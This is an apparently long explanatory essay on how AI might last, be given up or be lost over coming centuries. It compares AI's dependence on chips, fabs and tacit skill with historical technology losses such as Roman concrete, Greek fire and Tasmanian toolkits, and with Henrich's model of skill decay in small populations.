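# Will artificial intelligence last? How the technology could be lost, kept or rebuilt over the coming centuries

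## What it would mean for AI to last or to disappear

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that otherwise takes human judgement, such as writing, translating, programming and identifying diseased plants. Nearly all of today's systems are machine-learning models, programs whose behaviour comes from numbers that a computer gradually adjusted until the output fitted a large body of examples. As of December 2026, the industry's capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks it. The strongest models, which their owners keep closed, handle tasks that take a person eight to twelve hours or more. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts downloadable models about four months behind them.

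Few writers directly ask whether AI will still exist in several centuries or millennia. Most forecast something else, and the end of AI follows from it only with further argument. The economist Robin Hanson, in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, expects a shrinking world population to halt innovation for centuries, unless human-level AI (AI that can do nearly all the work people do, cheaply enough to replace them) arrives first. In Halloy, Nova and Monnin's *Au-delà du low tech*, a joint interview, the physicist José Halloy says industrial technologies are bound to disappear because they depend on finite fuel and ore, while John Michael Greer, in Ecosophia's *The End of the Bureaucratic Era*, argues that civilisations always build more than they can maintain. Front Porch Republic's *In Defense of Our Country* (2026) instead calls for resistance to AI and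 to the data centres that house it. By contrast, the writer Kevin Kelly maintains in *Technologies Don't Go Extinct*, on his blog The Technium, that no invention has ever vanished from the whole world. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that institutions staffed by advanced AI could keep themselves going for millions of years, though it claims only that this is feasible, not that it is likely.

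### Loss, disuse and relinquishment

These writers describe more than one kind of event. Halloy alone gives two reasons why industrial technologies must disappear, either because the fuel and ore run out or because societies abandon the technologies to survive a disrupted climate. The results would look similar from a distance, but only in the second case could people still have AI if they wanted it.

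*Loss* means that nobody can build or run AI any longer, even if they want to. *Relinquishment* means that a society gives up AI on purpose, by law, treaty, religion or custom. *Disuse* means that people could build or run AI but do not, because it no longer pays or interests them. The three differ in what it would take to bring AI back. Disuse can end as soon as someone is willing to pay for AI. Relinquishment lasts as long as the law or the conviction behind it. After a loss, somebody has to rebuild the missing machines and relearn the missing skills.

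Actual societies will be hard to sort into these categories. In *ICT Within Limits Is Bound To Be Old-Fashioned By Design*, Michel and Frenkiel (2025) propose that universities keep their computing alive on discarded equipment while use declines, "to close this damaging technological chapter". An outsider watching the servers shut down one by one would probably call that disuse, but it is slow relinquishment, because Michel and Frenkiel want the decline to be a collective decision. In Overcoming Bias' *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, Hanson expects insular religious communities to grow and to discard many present innovations. An outsider would find it just as hard to tell whether these communities had relinquished AI by forbidding it or had simply never bothered with it.

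AI could last even if a successor technology replaced its current form. People kept calculating after electronic calculators replaced slide rules. Likewise, AI would continue if a later method displaced today's models, or if computing moved from silicon to the living, low-power materials that Halloy would like technology to use, provided the replacement was still an artefact and still did the same work.

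*Persistence* means that AI exists somewhere in working order at the date in question, even if it was interrupted before then. This standard is easy to meet, because a country can lose or ban AI while its neighbours keep it. Copies of good models are already in so many places that no single government or accident could remove them all. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported that a French company had released one such model. A Chinese company released a still larger one in July 2026, and Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a model on public supercomputers and gave everything away.

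The other half of the definition, "at the date in question", allows for gaps, so AI could meet it in the year 3000 without having existed continuously until then. A small gap occurred in 2026. NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants* (2026) mentions that the US government had abruptly withdrawn two models made by the American company Anthropic, Fable and Mythos, over security concerns. By August, Mozilla was comparing Fable's list price with those of its rivals, which suggests that Fable was available again. That gap affected two products for weeks, while other AI kept running. The kind of gap that matters here would be worldwide and might last for centuries, and people living through it could not know whether AI would return.

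AI also doesn't have to be very capable to persist. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, from a model small enough to run on the phone. If one of those phones were the last device running AI, AI would still persist. A forecast should specify a level of capability, because "some AI in 2500" is a much weaker claim than "AI as capable as today's in 2500".

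### What a working AI consists of

Kimi K3, the Chinese model just mentioned, is a useful example because outsiders can download and examine it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. These are its *weights*, the numbers set during training, and anyone can copy them like any other file. They take up about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

Stored weights do nothing until a computer loads them and carries out the arithmetic. For large models this takes specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs) and their relatives, which are made in factories called *fabs*. Owners install these chips by the thousand in data centres, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes as warehouses that draw as much power as small cities. AI therefore depends on weights, software, chips, fabs, buildings, electricity and trained people. It also depends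 on somebody willing to pay, because even a technology that works perfectly falls into disuse if nobody funds it.

Running a model takes working software and skilled people as well as the weights, and both are easy to underrate. An engineer who posted a deployment report on Moonshot AI's download page tried to run K3 on two machines with eight NVIDIA H200 chips each. The attempt failed with one widely used program because a fault in how it loaded the weights filled about 130 gigabytes of memory on every chip, however many chips the engineer added, leaving too little for the model to work in. A different program loaded the same files at about 103 gigabytes per chip and ran, though the engineer had to make two repairs that the official instructions did not cover, one to the network settings and one to the place where the machines kept temporary files. The engineer wrote these repairs down,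 but much of this kind of skill is *tacit knowledge*, which people learn by practice and never fully write down, so copying the weights does not pass it on.

### Running a model, training one, and making the chips

Sixteen chips were enough to run one of the largest downloadable models. Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more, but only to serve many customers efficiently. The engineer's machines produced about 17 tokens (word fragments) a second for a single user and about 147 a second across 54 simultaneous requests, which is enough for an office. At full load, sixteen chips of that type draw about 11 kilowatts, not counting the rest of the equipment.

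Training, the process that produces the weights, takes far more power and money. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* puts the largest run to date at over 100 megawatts, several thousand times what those sixteen chips use, and Poleg's *The price of the frontier* estimates that the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and the data centres have grown too. The one at New Carlisle that Amazon and Anthropic share has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost $35 billion.

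Those figures are for frontier AI, which a society in difficulties would not need. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single site could train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, more than twenty times a month. A twentieth of that site, if maintained, could still train a model of that class about once a month.

The recipe for making a model might be missing even when its weights are public. NVIDIA's information page for Kimi K3 lists the size of the training data and the way Moonshot AI collected it as "undisclosed". Mozilla reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full data recipe. The Swiss model is the exception, with weights, data and training code all public. For most of the others, someone who has the weights can run and adapt the model but could not remake it from scratch. If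 the last copy were lost, that particular model could not be recreated, even if there were still plenty of working data centres.

Chipmaking has the greatest requirements, and they include physical materials that cannot be copied like a file. Halloy, Chatzimpiros and colleagues (2025) note in *The Physics of Sustainability* that electronic-grade silicon must contain less than one part per billion of impurities, and that producing a kilogram of copper from 1 per cent ore requires digging up and crushing 100 kilograms of rock. An essay in New Left Review lists some of what goes into a GPU (tantalum, palladium, cobalt, tungsten, hafnium, several plastics and many synthetic chemicals) and adds that long supply lines and trade secrets make the exact composition hard to discover.

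Software can take over part of the work of designing chips. Moonshot AI reports that K3, in one unattended 48-hour run, designed a chip of 4 square millimetres to run a tiny model built like K3 itself, and that the design produced over 8,700 tokens a second in simulation. Making the chip would still require a fab and its entire supply chain.

### How AI could go in stages

Because the needs differ so much, AI could disappear gradually. In an industrial decline, chipmaking would probably fail first, since it has the longest supply chain and the least tolerance for a break in it. The chips already in service would go on training and running models until they wore out. As their number fell, frontier training would become impossible, followed by the training of older and smaller models. Large models would still run for a while on whatever clusters people could keep together, and small ones would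 run for longer on single machines. AI would be lost in the strict sense only when the last machine failed, and until then it would persist in a shrinking form. The model files would remain after that until their storage decayed.

If demand for AI declined, skills would be lost in a different order. Investors could stop paying for frontier training while fabs kept making chips for cars and phones. People would then retain the hardest skill, chipmaking, and let the easier ones lapse.

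Most countries are already somewhere in the middle of the sequence. The cassava farmers have working AI on phones whose processors came from another continent. If the world stopped producing chips, their AI would keep working for as long as their phones did.

### Three cases

If an archive holds a perfect copy of a model but no computer anywhere can run it, the model is lost, because persistence requires working order. People could not practically run it with pencil and paper. Even a small model, with 4 billion weights, takes roughly 4 billion multiplications to produce each token, or word fragment, and a person doing one every ten seconds would need more than a thousand years. Still, this is a mild kind of loss. Forethought argues that error correction and scattered copies could preserve digital information for millions of years. If that is right, a later society that managed to build computers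 would not have to train the model again. It would also need the software, or a description full enough to rewrite it, and the trouble with K3's loading program suggests that archivists should take this requirement seriously.

Suppose one village has a salvaged computer running a small model. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025) describes the Chinese company Alibaba's small models, including one with 4 billion weights, as able to run on cheap hardware. At half a byte per weight, that model takes up about 2 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. People already salvage computer parts in this way. In the interview with Halloy, the anthropologist Nicolas Nova recalls makers of electronic instruments who pull the sound processors out of 1980s computers and wire them to modern parts, and Nova expects such reuse to spread as materials grow scarce. AI persists in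 that village, but it has already gone by Kelly's stricter test, which requires that someone still make the thing new. Kelly's test is the better guide for a forecast about the following century because it measures the capacity to continue, whereas persistence only describes whether AI exists at a given date.

The last case is a world that has banned AI and remembers it. If the ban holds everywhere, AI does not persist, though one hidden machine with a downloaded model would be enough to change that. Whether the world has relinquished AI or lost it depends on whether people remember how to build it. While chips, power stations and engineers are still at work for other purposes, the world has only relinquished AI, which could return soon after a repeal. If the ban lasts two hundred years, and the chip factories are shut and the engineers dead, people may still know that such machines existed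 and roughly how they worked, but be unable to make one. AI would then be lost, because repealing the ban would not bring it back.

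## Which technologies have been lost in the past

If Kevin Kelly is right that inventions don't vanish from the whole world, AI is unlikely to be lost. In *Immortal Technologies*, published in The Technium, he tested the idea on a page of farm implements from an 1898 catalogue by the American mail-order firm Montgomery Ward. He chose farm implements because he thought a hand-powered corn sheller was more likely to have vanished than a lamp or a hammer. He searched the web and found a newly made version of every item on the page. Even stone tools are still made. About 5,000 American amateurs chip flint by hand, and an archaeologist who studied them estimated that they make over a million arrowheads and spear points a year, which experts cannot tell from ancient ones.

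### The wager

In early 2011 Kelly repeated the claim on NPR, the American public radio network, and its science correspondent, Robert Krulwich, bet against him. Krulwich (2011), in *Krulwich Wonders*, took the claim to mean that every tool ever manufactured is still being made new somewhere, so antiques would not count. He had expected to find a counterexample within half an hour. He tried carbon paper, engine parts for steam cars, Palaeolithic hammers and six pages of farm tools from an 1895 Montgomery Ward catalogue, and found that all of them were still in production.

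Krulwich then asked his audience for suggestions and received about 2,500. NPR's *Am I Extinct* (2011) collected nominations, many of them followed by evidence that the supposedly extinct tool had survived. Users of the forum MetaFilter also looked for extinct tools in *No Tool is Gone, Under the Sun* (2011). They found that anvils, button hooks and 8-track tapes were all still available, and the shoe-shop X-ray machine was the only probable extinction. Krulwich rejected inventions that may have existed only as patents, such as a device for automatically tipping a bowler hat, and chose three finalists.

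One was the radium suppository, from before people understood what radiation does to the body. Another was the corvus, a spiked boarding bridge that the Romans dropped onto Carthaginian ships. The last was the memory of a 1950s Seeburg jukebox, made of small magnetic rings (ferrite cores) threaded with wire. It represented all the parts that disappear when a manufacturer discontinues the product that uses them. Kelly replied the same afternoon that he had found radioactive devices for treating the rectum, gangplanks for boats, and ferrite cores that manufacturers still make for purposes other than computing. Krulwich conceded, but said he couldn't decide whether Kelly had beaten him or "slid one by me".

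He had some reason to wonder, because the catalogue search was for the same tool, newly made, and a gangplank is only a relative of the corvus. Kelly himself concedes in The Technium that the result may be a game of semantics. Hobbyists make the claim even easier to defend. Techdirt's *Do Tools Ever Die Off?* noted that they are the main makers of stone hammers today, and the astrolabes that MetaFilter's users found on sale were reproductions. If replicas count, nothing that one enthusiast can make at home from a description will go extinct as long as the description survives.

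Krulwich also chose his ancient candidate badly. He had considered Greek fire, a Byzantine incendiary weapon, and the Antikythera mechanism, a Greek astronomical calculator, and passed over both for the corvus. Kelly's earlier post had already given up Greek fire as an exception, along with the knotted cords on which the Inca kept accounts. (He conceded too much on the cords, since scholars worked out how to read the numbers on them about a century ago. What the other cords record is still obscure.)

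A larger problem with applying the wager to AI is that it concerned only what people make today. A technology that vanished for eight hundred years and then came back would still count as surviving, and roughly this happened to several technologies.

### Writing in Greece after the Bronze Age

Officials in the palaces of Mycenaean Greece and Crete kept accounts of sheep, oil, bronze and rations on clay tablets, in a script that archaeologists call Linear B. Around 1200 BC the palaces burned and the script fell out of use. The Greek mainland then has no known writing for about four centuries, until Greeks adapted the Phoenician alphabet. By then nobody could read the old tablets, and they remained unreadable until the English architect Michael Ventris deciphered the script in 1952.

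The evidence for this loss is good, because excavators have found thousands of tablets from before the fires and none from after. Still, somebody may have gone on writing on skin or wood that has since rotted. The loss was also local. People in Egypt and the Phoenician cities wrote throughout, and Cypriots kept a script related to Linear B and used it for Greek. On the mainland, essentially only the palaces had used writing. The surviving tablets are nearly all palace accounts, with no letters or poems, so when the palaces stopped needing accounts there was little reason to train another scribe.

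### Roman building

The Roman losses were broader and took longer. Roman engineers built aqueducts and other very large structures with pozzolana cement, a mortar that hardens under water. According to the economics paper *Technological progress and regress in pre-industrial times* (Aiyar, Dalgaard and Moav, 2008), western Europeans lost the method after the empire fell and relearned or reinvented it only in the early thirteenth century. In 1418, when Florence announced a competition to design its cathedral dome, contemporaries regarded the job as the architectural challenge of the age, although the Pantheon in Rome, whose dome is less than two feet narrower, had stood for almost thirteen centuries. Fifteenth-century Romans drank from the Tiber, and many believed that one of the ruined aqueducts had once carried olive oil from Naples.

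Roman building technology was only partly lost. The recipe for concrete survived because the Roman architect Vitruvius had written down proportions for the mortar, and monks went on copying his book through the Middle Ages. Stories about a lost secret of Roman concrete usually come from research into why it has lasted so well rather than how to mix it. At least one aqueduct, the Aqua Virgo, kept delivering some water to medieval Rome. In Constantinople, builders raised the great dome of Hagia Sophia in the 530s, after the western empire had fallen. Brunelleschi, who won the commission for the dome of Florence's cathedral, studied the Pantheon closely but built in brick, so he did not revive its concrete.

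For about eight centuries, western Europeans didn't build in Roman concrete or on the Roman scale, even though a written recipe and the finished buildings were available. That claim is better supported than the broader one that Roman concrete was forgotten. The long gap is a discouraging precedent for anyone who hopes to preserve AI by archiving documentation.

The loss of smaller crafts varied by region. Aiyar and colleagues list the potter's wheel, fired brick and hydraulic mining among the losses, but the potter's wheel disappeared from Britain and not from Italy. They also cite a 1990 archaeological survey in which watermill finds peak in the second and third centuries. These finds are a weak guide to what medieval people could do, since the Domesday survey of 1086 counted roughly 6,000 mills in England alone.

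Invention continued even after the Roman economy began to fail. *Romae Industriae*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the mouldboard plough and the crank with connecting rod appeared only in the third century or later, when the empire was past its peak. A third-century carving from Hierapolis, in modern Turkey, shows the crank in a water-powered saw for cutting stone. These were years of civil war and collapsing currency. Rome's best new machines were thus a poor guide to its prospects, and the rate at which AI models improve may be a similarly poor guide to how long AI will last.

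### Greek fire

Byzantine crews sprayed Greek fire, a burning liquid, at enemy ships through a bronze tube called a siphon. It stuck to whatever it hit and kept burning on water. Charles and Anagnostou-Laoutides (2026), in *Greek fire was the most devastating weapon in the Eastern Roman empire*, date its naval use from about 673 to at least the 1180s. They write that the recipe was lost when the empire fell in 1453. It may have been lost much earlier, because accounts of the crusaders' attack on Constantinople in 1203 mention improvised fireships but not Greek fire.

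*'Greek fire' revisited* (Haldon, 2006) reports wide agreement that Greek fire was a petroleum-based liquid, unrelated to explosive mixtures of sulphur, quicklime or saltpetre, although reference works such as World History Encyclopedia still list all three as ingredients. Haldon led a team that tried to reproduce the weapon in 2002 and settled on a light crude oil from the region between the Black Sea and the Caspian, perhaps thickened with pine resin. The exact mixture and the way the Byzantines handled it remain unknown, but armies have had flamethrowers for a century, so people can still do what Greek fire did.

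Historians have two explanations for the loss of Greek fire, and the evidence doesn't settle between them. Charles allows that the Byzantines either forgot how to propel the flame or lost control of the oil as their empire shrank. The supply explanation has some support from a tenth-century imperial manual, which lists sources of crude oil around the northern Black Sea and the Caucasus. *About the Bosporos Oil of Constantine VII Porphyrogenitus* (Naumenko, 2019) discusses the archaeological evidence for oil fields on the strait between the Black Sea and the Sea of Azov. The case for forgetting rests on secrecy, because each group of technicians knew only its own component. This secrecy worked against enemies, and Bulgarian forces who captured 36 siphons and some of the liquid early in the ninth century couldn't use them. It also meant that the Byzantines could lose the whole weapon by losing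 any one group.

### The Antikythera mechanism

Kelly gives the popular version of this story in The Technium's *Ratcheting Up Autonomy*. In his account, Greek craftsmen of about 100 BC built a portable geared calculator that could predict eclipses. Every example disappeared without influencing later technology, and nobody matched the workmanship until the clocks of the eighteenth century.

The Antikythera mechanism is the only ancient Greek geared astronomical instrument known to survive. Sponge divers recovered its corroded fragments from a shipwreck in 1901. It has thirty known gears, and it was probably not unique, since Cicero describes similar devices. Simple gearing probably carried on in the eastern Mediterranean and the Islamic world, while work as elaborate as the Greek instrument disappeared for up to fourteen centuries. A Byzantine sundial from around the sixth century contains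 a simple geared calendar, and the Persian scholar al-Biruni described a closely related device in about 1000. In 1364 Giovanni de' Dondi of Padua completed an astronomical clock with about a hundred wheels. Nobody knows how many workshops made instruments like the Greek one, or when the last workshop closed.

### Causes

Aiyar and colleagues offer a model of how a society can lose techniques it still wants. Using a technique carries a fixed cost, so producers use it only if the market is large enough to cover that cost. If an epidemic cuts the population, total demand falls, and producers abandon the techniques that were barely profitable. The model assumes that people pass on only the techniques they use, so the next generation never learns the rest. After the epidemic ends, the economy is less productive than before and can't feed as many people, and a smaller population means a smaller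 market for any technique that somebody rediscovers. Knowledge and population therefore recover slowly together.

In the terms used earlier for AI, the model describes disuse turning into loss within a generation. It fits Roman building well. The cities, armies and emperors that had ordered aqueducts and harbours shrank or disappeared, and masons had no reason to teach skills that no client would pay for. Linear B is an extreme case, because the only demand for it came from a few palaces.

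Broken trade may have caused the loss of Greek fire, and it contributed to the loss of Roman harbour concrete, whose builders shipped volcanic ash from the Bay of Naples as far as Palestine. Secrecy clearly contributed only to the loss of Greek fire. The death of practitioners matters most where there were few to start with, as there must have been for the geared instruments. Tasmania's lost bone tools and some modern weapons materials also fit this pattern. These causes can reinforce each other, since a state that guards a secret keeps the number of practitioners low, and a craft with few customers also supports few practitioners.

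AI is vulnerable to all of these. It needs paying customers on an enormous scale, chips whose production spans many countries, and training recipes that most companies keep secret. Aiyar and colleagues would resist so direct a comparison, since their model covers only pre-industrial societies, where technical knowledge existed mainly in people's heads. They contrast these with the modern world, which keeps its blueprints in books and computers. That difference should make losses rarer. But medieval copyists in western Europe preserved Vitruvius's instructions even though nobody there was paid to follow them.

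### Hand tools and large systems

One person or a small workshop can make nearly everything that passed Kelly's test from materials close at hand. A flint knife takes a suitable stone and some practice, and farm tools from a Victorian catalogue take a forge and a carpenter's bench. Most of the technologies that disappeared for centuries depended on an organisation. An aqueduct needed surveyors, quarries, lime kilns, transport and a treasury. Greek fire needed oil wells, special ships, pumps and trained crews as well as a recipe. Even Linear B, which took only a stylus and wet clay, had no use without a palace bureaucracy to read it.

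This suggests that a better test than the wager's is whether people could make the missing thing with the skills and equipment they still have. By that test, Kelly's answer about the corvus was stronger than it looked, because a shipwright who builds gangplanks could quickly build a corvus. But masons in eighth-century Gaul could not have built the Pantheon, even if they still built smaller domes and arches.

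Places Journal's *Extinct*, an essay on vanished designs, agrees with Kelly that few objects die out completely and that hobbyists and collectors keep many of them going. It adds that when an object does disappear, a network of skills and habits disappears with it, and that some designs, such as the flying boat, failed because they needed larger infrastructure that nobody built. Another of its examples is Concorde, which last flew in 2003. Kelly could reply that air forces still buy supersonic aircraft, but hobbyists could not keep an airliner like Concorde in service.

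AI belongs partly to each kind. The weights and the software are closer to a text than to an aqueduct. *Technologies Don't Die* (2011), a blog post that took Kelly's side, argues that digital formats are not becoming obsolete, and mentions a 28-year-old hard disk that still worked. If that holds, a file of weights should stay readable for as long as people have general-purpose computers. But the fact that an old disk still works doesn't show that anyone can make another one.

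AI belongs among the products of large systems because it depends on chips. An amateur can assemble a computer from bought parts but can't make a modern processor, and no hobby clubs keep chipmaking alive as they do flint-knapping. Kelly's reply that manufacturers still make ferrite cores for other purposes would apply to AI processors only while fabs stayed open to make other chips.

Kelly also argues, in *Ratcheting Up Autonomy*, that large systems are safer than this implies because size gives a technology inertia. The United States settled its electrical voltages and frequencies by about 1900 and has kept them since, and the Roman aqueduct at Segovia carried water for 75 generations. New technologies also tend to build on old ones without replacing them, so the digital economy depends on heavy industry, which depends on farming. He borrows a fable from the economist Herbert Simon about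 two watchmakers who each assemble watches from a thousand parts. One adds the parts one at a time, and the unfinished watch falls apart whenever the telephone rings. The other builds sub-assemblies of ten parts, so an interruption undoes only the one being assembled. Kelly argues that technology as a whole is built the second way, so a setback can send it back only as far as the last stable layer.

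This argument is persuasive for farming and metalworking. For AI it points almost the other way, because AI is the top layer and so would be the unfinished work lost in an interruption. Early medieval Europe behaved much as the fable predicts. People kept ploughing and forging iron, but the aqueducts fell into ruin. Segovia's aqueduct is a poor counterexample, because generations could repair it but had lost the ability to build another. AI hardware is even less likely to survive that way, since stone arches can stand for two thousand years with modest upkeep and graphics processors are not expected to.

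### Forgotten losses and regional ones

Kelly's main evidence is a series of failed searches for extinct tools, but such searches can only test tools that somebody remembers. Linear B is known because the fires that destroyed the palaces baked the clay tablets. The Antikythera mechanism is known because its ship sank, since on land somebody would probably have melted the bronze for scrap. Archaeologists find ancient watermills mainly where the ground is wet or hard to reach, and the 1990 survey that Aiyar and colleagues cite infers that many other kinds of machine have rotted away unseen. They add that Rome supplies so many of the known losses partly because its history is so well documented. More techniques must have been lost than the list shows, but no one can estimate how many more, so the famous cases can't be used to calculate a rate of loss per century.

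People tend to exaggerate the losses they do remember, because these make good stories. For example, Kelly states that no Arabic copy of the physician al-Razi's great medical encyclopedia has ever been found, but the US National Library of Medicine owns an Arabic volume of it from 1094.

The other bias is geographic. Every loss described here was regional, and neighbours often helped to repair it. The Greeks got writing back from the Phoenicians, and Western Europe recovered much of its Greek medicine from the Islamic world, where scholars had kept and extended it. AI's files have far more places to survive than any ancient craft had, but countries on every continent buy advanced chips from the same few firms. A failure at those firms would affect all of these countries at about the same time. History has no example of an industrial technology failing everywhere at once, and we can't tell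 from the ancient cases how long recovery would take if no neighbour still had the skill to teach.

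## How skills die out when few people practise them

For about ten thousand years, Aboriginal Tasmanians had no neighbours from whom they could relearn a lost skill. Their ancestors had walked from Australia about 34,000 years ago, when the sea was lower, and rising water cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By the time Europeans began to arrive, the Tasmanians' entire toolkit had about two dozen items. People 200 kilometres north across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and sewn bark canoes. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004) argued in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that the isolated population was so small that people had too few others to learn from, and the harder skills decayed a little in each generation even though everyone was trying to copy the best practitioner alive.

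### Henrich's model

Suppose N people each have some level of skill at making fishing nets, and all the learners in the next generation try to copy the best net-maker. Most fall short, typically by an amount a, which is larger for skills that are harder to learn. The learners' skill also varies, with a spread of b, because they misread the technique in different ways or try their own ideas. A few lucky ones end up better than the person they copied.

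Henrich draws each learner's result from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with its longer tail on the high side. The peak of the curve lies a below the skill of the person copied, and the average lies 0.577b above the peak. The best of N people on such a curve will be, on average, b ln N above the group's average (ln is the natural logarithm). So by copying the best practitioner, the new generation gains b ln N over the old average, and through imperfect copying it loses a − 0.577b. Together these give:

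change in average skill per generation = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

Average skill holds steady when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at a critical number of learners, N* = exp(a/b − 0.577). If a is seven times b, N* is about 616. With fewer than N* learners, average skill falls every generation.

Henrich started from an estimate of 4,000 inhabitants for Tasmania. He left out children and assumed that men and women practised different crafts, which gave 1,000 learners for any one craft, or 800 without old people. A group of 800 would slowly improve at a skill with a ratio of 7 but get steadily worse at one with a ratio of 8, which needs about 1,670 learners to be maintained. The same fall in population can therefore cause difficult crafts to decline while easier ones keep improving.

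The number of learners enters the equation only through its logarithm, so multiplying it by ten adds only 2.3b per generation. Difficulty has a much larger effect. A skill with a ratio of 9 needs about 4,550 learners, but if better teaching lowered the ratio to 7, 616 would be enough. Making a skill easier to copy therefore helps a small community far more than recruiting a few extra apprentices.

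### What happened in Tasmania

The clearest archaeological evidence concerns bone tools. At Rocky Cape, on Tasmania's north-west coast, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone one in layers from 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone one in layers from 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago the bone tools had disappeared. Fish bones disappear at around the same time, and Europeans later recorded that Tasmanians refused fish with disgust. Wear marks suggest that people had used some of the bone tools to make warm clothing, so that may have disappeared too. Stone tools became smaller and finer, as the model would predict for an easier skill. Some of this evidence is disputed. One archaeologist thinks the fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, and Henrich accepts that Tasmanians may never have had some of the tools on his list.

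Other researchers had argued that Tasmanians had no use for these things, because grease kept out the cold and seals were better food than fish. Henrich responds by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, which is colder and where people also lived on seals, shellfish and birds. The Fuegians had nets, harpoons, sewn capes and bone-tipped arrows that took 14 steps and seven different tools to make. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with larger groups to the north. This makes it hard to believe that Tasmania's climate made such tools pointless, although comparing two places can't isolate the effect of population size.

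In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) disputed both the model and the Tasmanian example. According to them, bone points are the only artefact that Tasmanians are known to have given up, and these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on weaving baskets and building bark canoes, which are harder to make, whereas the model predicts that the hardest skills disappear first. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues deferred discussion of Tasmania to a separate paper and said that little in the theory depended on it. That may be true, but it leaves the most famous example of the effect in doubt.

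They did better on the question of how people learn. Vaesen and colleagues objected that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents, and that population size makes no difference in simulations where they learn only from parents. But the original paper had already considered learners who copy the best practitioner only some of the time. In that case skill changes more slowly, but the critical population size stays the same. The field studies mostly describe this kind of mixed learning. Among the Aka of central Africa, people say they learned most things from a parent, but boys also learn from great elephant hunters.

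Vaesen and colleagues also point out that skill depends on practice, so a shrinking group could make up for the loss by training harder. The model leaves this out, which matters for modern industries because they can spend more on training.

The anthropologist Dwight Read, the model's most persistent critic, argues in *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model* that it contradicts what is known about hunter-gatherers. Field data partly support him. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that had tested population size against at least one rival explanation. Only two favoured population size, and both covered people who produced their own food. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, also found that larger populations had richer toolkits in a sample of 40 farming and herding groups. Surveys cited in *Expanding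 the causal menu* found that, among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicts toolkits better than population size does.

Henrich and colleagues reply that these studies should have counted all the people who share what they know, as the model requires, rather than the size of a single group. Those people can belong to several neighbouring groups. In the simulations reported in *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers*, contact between camps could prevent losses even when people were thinly spread. The reply is fair, but it makes the hypothesis very hard to refute, because nobody can count who talked to whom in prehistory. The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. In *Reply to Henrich et al*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) say they never denied that population size can matter, only that archaeologists can use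 it to explain the past.

### Laboratory tests

Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes a laboratory experiment in which Maxime Derex and his coworkers put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each student watched a video on how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, then drew these tools over 15 rounds of a computer game. The tools were less likely to deteriorate in larger groups, which were also more likely to keep making both kinds.

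Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the larger groups had done worse for their size. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, estimated that any one player had an 80 per cent chance of making only the simpler tool, the arrowhead, by the end. On that figure, a pair has a 36 per cent chance of including someone who still makes nets, and a group of sixteen has a 97 per cent chance, even if its members are no more skilful. Players in larger groups seemed more likely to make nets, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore mainly supports a simple form of the idea, that a skill is safer when more people might be keeping it up.

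Derex and Mesoudi's *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures* lists five experiments that found a benefit from larger groups and two that didn't. In one of the five, Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues' *Sociality influences cultural complexity*, learners had either one teacher or five for tasks such as tying complicated knots, and those with five did better. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues' *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) describes an experiment in which 543 people made paper planes after inspecting planes by one, two or four predecessors. Over eight generations of participants, flights got 1.21 metres longer when each person had one predecessor, but did not reliably improve with two or four. Participants had to look at all their predecessors' planes, including bad ones, and Fay and colleagues suspect that this overloaded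 their memories. Having more teachers may help only when learners can pick out the good ones and ignore the rest.

Modern industry can draw on billions of people, but it divides them into specialities, some of them very small. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* models a society split into guilds and finds that such a society may hold more skills in total but lose them more easily, because only one guild knows each skill.

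### FOGBANK

FOGBANK is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead that American submarines carry. The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it until 1989, and the production facility was later torn down. About a decade after production ended, the government decided to refurbish the W76 and needed more FOGBANK. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the nuclear weapons agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Relearning the process took years, cost tens of millions of dollars and delayed the refurbished warhead.

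The engineers rebuilt the process as well as they could, but the product still had faults. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009) explains why. The old material needed an impurity from one of its ingredients to work, but modern suppliers cleaned that ingredient more thoroughly and removed the impurity. The original workers had never known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have written it down or told anyone after they retired.

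Henrich's model describes slow decay among people who still practise a craft, whereas at Y-12 the practice stopped. The United States was able to make FOGBANK again because it still had chemists, money and old warheads containing finished material to compare with the new batches. A society that had lost those as well would have had much more trouble.

### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

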